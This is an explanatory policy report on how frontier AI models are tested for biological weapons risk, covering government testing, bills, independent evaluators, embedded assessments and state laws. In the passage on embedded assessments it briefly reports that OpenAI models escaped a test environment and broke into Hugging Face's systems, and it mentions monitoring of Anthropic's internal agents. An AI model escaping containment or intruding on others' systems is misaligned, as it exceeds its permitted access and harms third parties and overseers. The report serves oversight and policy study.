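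Governments also formed a network of their AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common testing methods. A joint exercise that UK AISI reported in 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Biology is harder to test jointly, because members would have to share test questions and threat intelligence that they may not want other governments to have.

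### US federal policy and the turn towards hacking

Biological weapons were once central to US policy on frontier models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to give the government their safety test results, including any on whether a model could help with biological weapons. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. A 2024 Senate bill also listed biological weapons first among the weapons that advanced AI might help to develop.

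President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration still named biological weapons as a possible danger. It asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but companies did not have to take part.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a more formal testing system, but for hacking rather than biological weapons risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability. If a participating developer's model scores high enough, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the model is first released to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House had finished the framework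 by August, and Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) confirms that companies may decline to take part.

The framework therefore does not provide for biological testing. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it. The Federation wants federally funded research centers to check the NSA's work, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Los Alamos is also a center of this type, so a biological version of the proposal could start there.

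The executive branch can restrict AI models without a compulsory testing system. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) reports that four House members, from both parties, asked for the technical evaluations and legal authority behind the decision. The order had expressly ruled out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions amount to one.

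### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace voluntary access with a legal duty. They differ on which part of the government would do the testing and what would happen after a bad result.

| Bill | Government tester | Access | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley, September 2025 | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing programme | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Warner, July 2026 | NSA | 21 days before release | Fines of at least $100,000 a day |
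| Warner, September 2026 | New board in the Commerce Department | 45 days before release | Enforceable standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of December 2026 | Evaluators inside the companies | Before internal use or release | Commerce secretary can block release |

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the September bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. Republicans are not united on this. Josh Hawley, who sponsored the 2025 bill,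 also supports compulsory testing before release. Warner plans to keep pushing the September bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

Biology falls within the scope of Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), but gets little attention. The bill covers models that could seriously endanger public health. A new board would develop the tests, and its members would need top-secret clearances. The commerce and treasury secretaries and the heads of the NSA, the cybersecurity agency and the national standards institute would choose the government members. Neither the health department nor the Department of Energy would choose any. The outside members would mainly be AI specialists, although the commerce secretary could look for other expertise.

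The same bill would give the NSA a model's parameters. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the developer would still not need approval before release or have to fix anything the government found. The fines would be for withholding a model, so a company that handed over a dangerous one could still release it on schedule.

The SAFE AI Act would close that gap. Its three House sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three serious proposals now in Congress. The other two would leave the testing to independent organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18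 months, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

### The case for compulsory testing

Biosecurity scholars called for compulsory evaluation before most of these bills existed. In *Science* in August 2024, Doni Bloomfield, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues, several of them at Johns Hopkins University, argued that voluntary commitments could not be enough. Their main concern was models trained on biological data, which can help design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. They wanted governments to require tests of models trained with very large amounts of computing power or especially sensitive data, and to leave most biological models alone. Assessors could use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so that the test itself would not create a hazard.

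The argument has since spread to frontier models generally. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent evaluations. They objected mainly that voluntary arrangements reach only as far as the companies allow. This applies to both the UK institute and CAISSI. A company that expects a bad result can decline the test, even though its model is the one that most needs testing.

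The most practical objection to government testing is delay. Under a 45-day rule, the government's reviews of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks apart, would have overlapped for more than three weeks, and several other companies would have been in the queue. But 45 days would be too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's, so a government tester would need the same mix of quick tests and slower trials that METR proposes for developers. Letting the tester skip a full review when a new model barely differed from the last would save time, but someone would have to verify that the difference was small.

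A legal duty would not protect a tester from political pressure and could increase it. If a commerce secretary can block a release, companies have more reason to lobby that secretary, and a president could use the power to punish or favour a company. Published criteria would make political influence easier to detect. A government could state what level of ability leads to a delay, and report whether a named model reached it, without revealing test questions. EO 14409 provides for neither, as its benchmark is classified.

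A national law would not cover every model, because a foreign developer can publish an open-weight model without first giving the US or UK government access to it. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, but it was about hacking. In the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), Democratic senators warned that unpredictable US oversight gives customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models. Testing such a model after release could still help health agencies and DNA suppliers learn what to prepare for.

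Even for domestic models, a test before release can miss what users later discover. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, wants lawmakers to combine such tests with a system for reporting harmful incidents. In biology, such a system would give government testers some of the evidence of real misuse that only developers now have.

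## Independent evaluators and the laws that would require them

An evaluator outside both industry and government could avoid the developers' conflict of interest and the political pressure on government testers. But the developer still controls access to an unreleased model and often pays for the test. The evaluator's independence therefore depends largely on its contract with the developer.

### SecureBio's overlapping roles

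SecureBio, the nonprofit that built the Virology Capabilities Test, works with most of the leading developers. *2025 in Review*, by its directors Mueller and Donoughe (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks. The newer tests include private question sets on molecular biology and human pathogens, as well as agent tasks. In one group of tasks, agents could use AI protein-design tools but were inconsistent on design jobs with several steps.

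SecureBio licenses its tests to developers, collects expert scores for comparison, checks the quality of tests and assesses whole models before release. In 2025 it also helped make models safer by supplying training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers can use to keep hazardous material out of a model's training data. Developers used this help in designing several frontier models.

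SecureBio has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and has received several smaller grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Developers also pay it for licences. In 2025 it gained a research contract with CAISI, as the US testing center was then called, and became part of another with the European Union's AI Office. The multi-year grant probably makes it easier for SecureBio to cope with losing a developer's business, but SecureBio does not say in its review how much of its income depends on developers.

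These roles can conflict. Suppose SecureBio leaves a dangerous topic off the list it gives a developer. Its tests may well have the same gap, and the model would then pass because it was never tested on that topic. If SecureBio found that the filtering had failed, that would also reflect badly on its advice, and it might lose a licence by publishing a critical report. No one has shown that this has affected a result, and the overlap is useful because the few people who know which topics are dangerous are well placed to write the tests. A second organisation could check any model that SecureBio had helped to make safer.

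*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists SecureBio among the evaluators that have tested models with their refusals removed. Outside evaluators typically reach a model through a programming interface (API), so they can send it questions but cannot see how the company trained it or what its own testers found. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees the contracts behind such tests, and that developers can strongly influence an evaluation's timing, scope and publication. Readers of a favourable result usually cannot tell whether the evaluator would have been free to publish a bad one.

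In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, SecureBio similarly objects that companies often decide what outsiders test and need not act on the findings. It also fears that governments will improvise when a model becomes dangerous in biology, as the Commerce Department did over hacking concerns in June 2026, when it reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys. It also proposes some protection from lawsuits for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems, standardised tests, and rules that keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default.

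The purchasing rule may be the easiest of these to adopt because the government can set conditions in its own contracts, but a company that does not sell to the government could ignore it. SecureBio would gain business if evaluations became compulsory, so it is worth checking whether people who do not sell tests make the same complaints.

The other contractors on the Claude Mythos 5.1 assessment had narrower jobs. One was Deloitte, which bought the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2024. Such a contractor can vouch for its own work but not for the developer's conclusion.

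### The terms of a contract

An evaluator that hopes a developer will hire it again has a reason to soften bad news. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, rotate staff between reviews and wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Rotation means that new staff have to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and a waiting period makes recruitment harder. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors. Regulators could, for example, charge all large developers a levy and assign the evaluators themselves.

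The version of the model that evaluators test also matters. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses of the early version of Mythos 5.1 were exaggerated, so an outsider with only that version might have underestimated the risk without knowing why. An evaluator needs a version without refusals to judge the model's ability and the finished product to judge its safeguards.

Evaluators can run only the tests that fit in the time they have, so a short review rules out a laboratory trial. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from following up an unexpected finding.

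Some biological information is too dangerous to publish, so some redaction is unavoidable, but a developer with the right to redact could also remove findings that are only embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers be allowed to redact only specified kinds of sensitive information, and that the evaluator keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Some agreements might instead include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of all the findings, so the public would learn only that a review took place.

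Even a full report may not lead to any action. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. A board can delay a release, but a government needs the legal power to do so, which neither the UK institute nor its US counterpart has.

### Embedded assessments

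In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually in the company's offices. Other industries have long had something similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and Anthropic fixed one bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information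 beyond an agreed description of the review.

Later agreements go further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

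Neither of the assessments from earlier in 2026 covered biology. None of OpenAI's four partners is a biosecurity organisation, although a METR researcher helped run the Active Site trial. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with agent monitoring, internal security and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). These depend on a company's internal systems, whereas testing a finished model typically needs only API access.

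That is true of a question set, but a biological weapons assessment also depends on expert opinions and a company's choices. An embedded biologist could read the red-teamers' unredacted ratings, find out which tests the company ran but did not report, and examine records of suspicious users. A reader of a system card can do none of this, so biology seems a good candidate for the next agreements.

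### Levels of assurance

Embedded access alone does not let the public judge how far to trust a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a company's safety practices as well as its models.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more nonpublic information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3, they take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

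An AAL-1 audit might confirm a model's score on a virology test. An AAL-2 audit might also establish that the company had reported all its experts' ratings, including the worrying ones. Even at a higher assurance level, the experts could still be wrong about how much the model would help an attacker.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, and to expire when those no longer hold. Under this rule, an audit of Fable 5's biology filters would have expired the day Anthropic loosened them in August 2026. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

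### What the laws require

Two American states have passed laws that treat outside assessment quite differently. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, and the European Union and the White House have each produced a voluntary document. Under all five texts, the developer chooses the assessor.

| Rule | Status | Outside assessment | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
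| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yearly compliance audit | Public, with redactions | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeats |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | Public sees a summary of any outside role | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | Public and state officials, with redactions | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |
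| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Model tests, with exceptions | EU AI Office; public summary where necessary | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Check of internal controls | Board committee | None |

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue those that did not. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is fair in biology, where some of the most worrying tools are small models trained on biological data.

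SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies on disclosure. A large developer must describe its approach to outside assessment and report how far third parties were involved with each new frontier model, but it can lawfully report that it used none.

Illinois and New York have since adopted the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois added the yearly audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", the law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act covers the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

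The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's main safety and reporting duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The Act does not require the auditor to test the model. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the annual audit more easily than a company with an ambitious one, which could fail over a missed step. An outsider would still learn from the audit whether a company had done what its system card describes.

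Auditors get access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require them to read these on its premises and can restrict their notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

The Act bars payment that depends on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether SecureBio could audit a company that licenses its tests. The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

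The EU's Code comes closest to requiring outside tests of the model itself. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, and biological weapons are among the risks they must assess. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fail to appoint a qualified evaluator. Few organisations can assess biological weapons risk, so a developer could have a genuine reason to use the second exception. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act but can demonstrate compliance in another way.

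On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including biosecurity risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
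3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The accord does commit six large companies to the principle of external checks, which could make it harder for them to oppose a law requiring such checks.

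A 2026 Virginia law orders a study of "independent verification organizations", private expert bodies that would check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that pass. In Congress, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) provides for such organisations. If developers could choose among competing verifiers, the most lenient one might attract the most business, so the rigour of the checks would depend heavily on who approved the verifiers and could disqualify them.

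### Shortages, leaks and costs

The most immediate objection to compulsory outside assessment is that too few people can do it. METR has had trouble finding good staff, and SecureBio tripled its team in 2025 but still has a limited number of virologists. A law that took effect immediately might produce many superficial audits. Illinois has left about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, which gives firms some time to train people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their expertise, so that a firm experienced in audits could work with one that knows biology.

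Each additional evaluator could leak dangerous material. The most dangerous leaks would be a model that doesn't refuse requests and detailed notes on what it got right. Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk because the company can supply the computers, log what evaluators do and stop them from taking copies away. But this arrangement also gives the company more control over the evidence, so the evaluator needs a guaranteed right to keep records that support its conclusions.

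Small developers would struggle to pay for such reviews. The Illinois revenue threshold protects them, and the Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. However, a company below either limit could still release a capable model, particularly as training becomes more efficient. If it published the parameters, no later audit could undo the release. A public fund for testing such models would close this gap without charging the company.

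### Open-weight models and the gpt-oss review

Some supporters of open-weight models suspect that their opponents exaggerate biological risk to get the models restricted. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that the research behind proposals to restrict open models had not shown that they helped more than existing sources of information. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

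The critics had a good case at the time, since RAND's early trial had found no significant uplift. The evidence of uplift on computer-based tasks is now much stronger, although laboratory evidence is still weak. Developers of closed models stand to gain from limits on open ones, which is a good reason to have someone else do the assessment. An evaluator that depends on fees from those developers may not convince the critics either.

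The standard of proof matters as much as who does the assessment. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, requiring proof of safety before an open release would amount to banning such releases. A more workable rule would be based on how much a model adds to what people can already download.

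OpenAI took roughly this approach before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology, to estimate what an attacker could achieve with a downloaded copy. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed o3 model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. OpenAI accepted that the release might add some biological capability but judged the increase over existing open models to be small.

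METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They read a draft of the study and nonpublic details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added a troubleshooting test and replaced an outdated version of a virology test.

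OpenAI chose the reviewers, decided which advice to follow and made the release decision itself. The reviewers mostly assessed its method rather than repeating the whole assessment. But they found weaknesses in the tests before the release, when OpenAI could still correct them and, if the new results had been bad enough, keep the parameters private.
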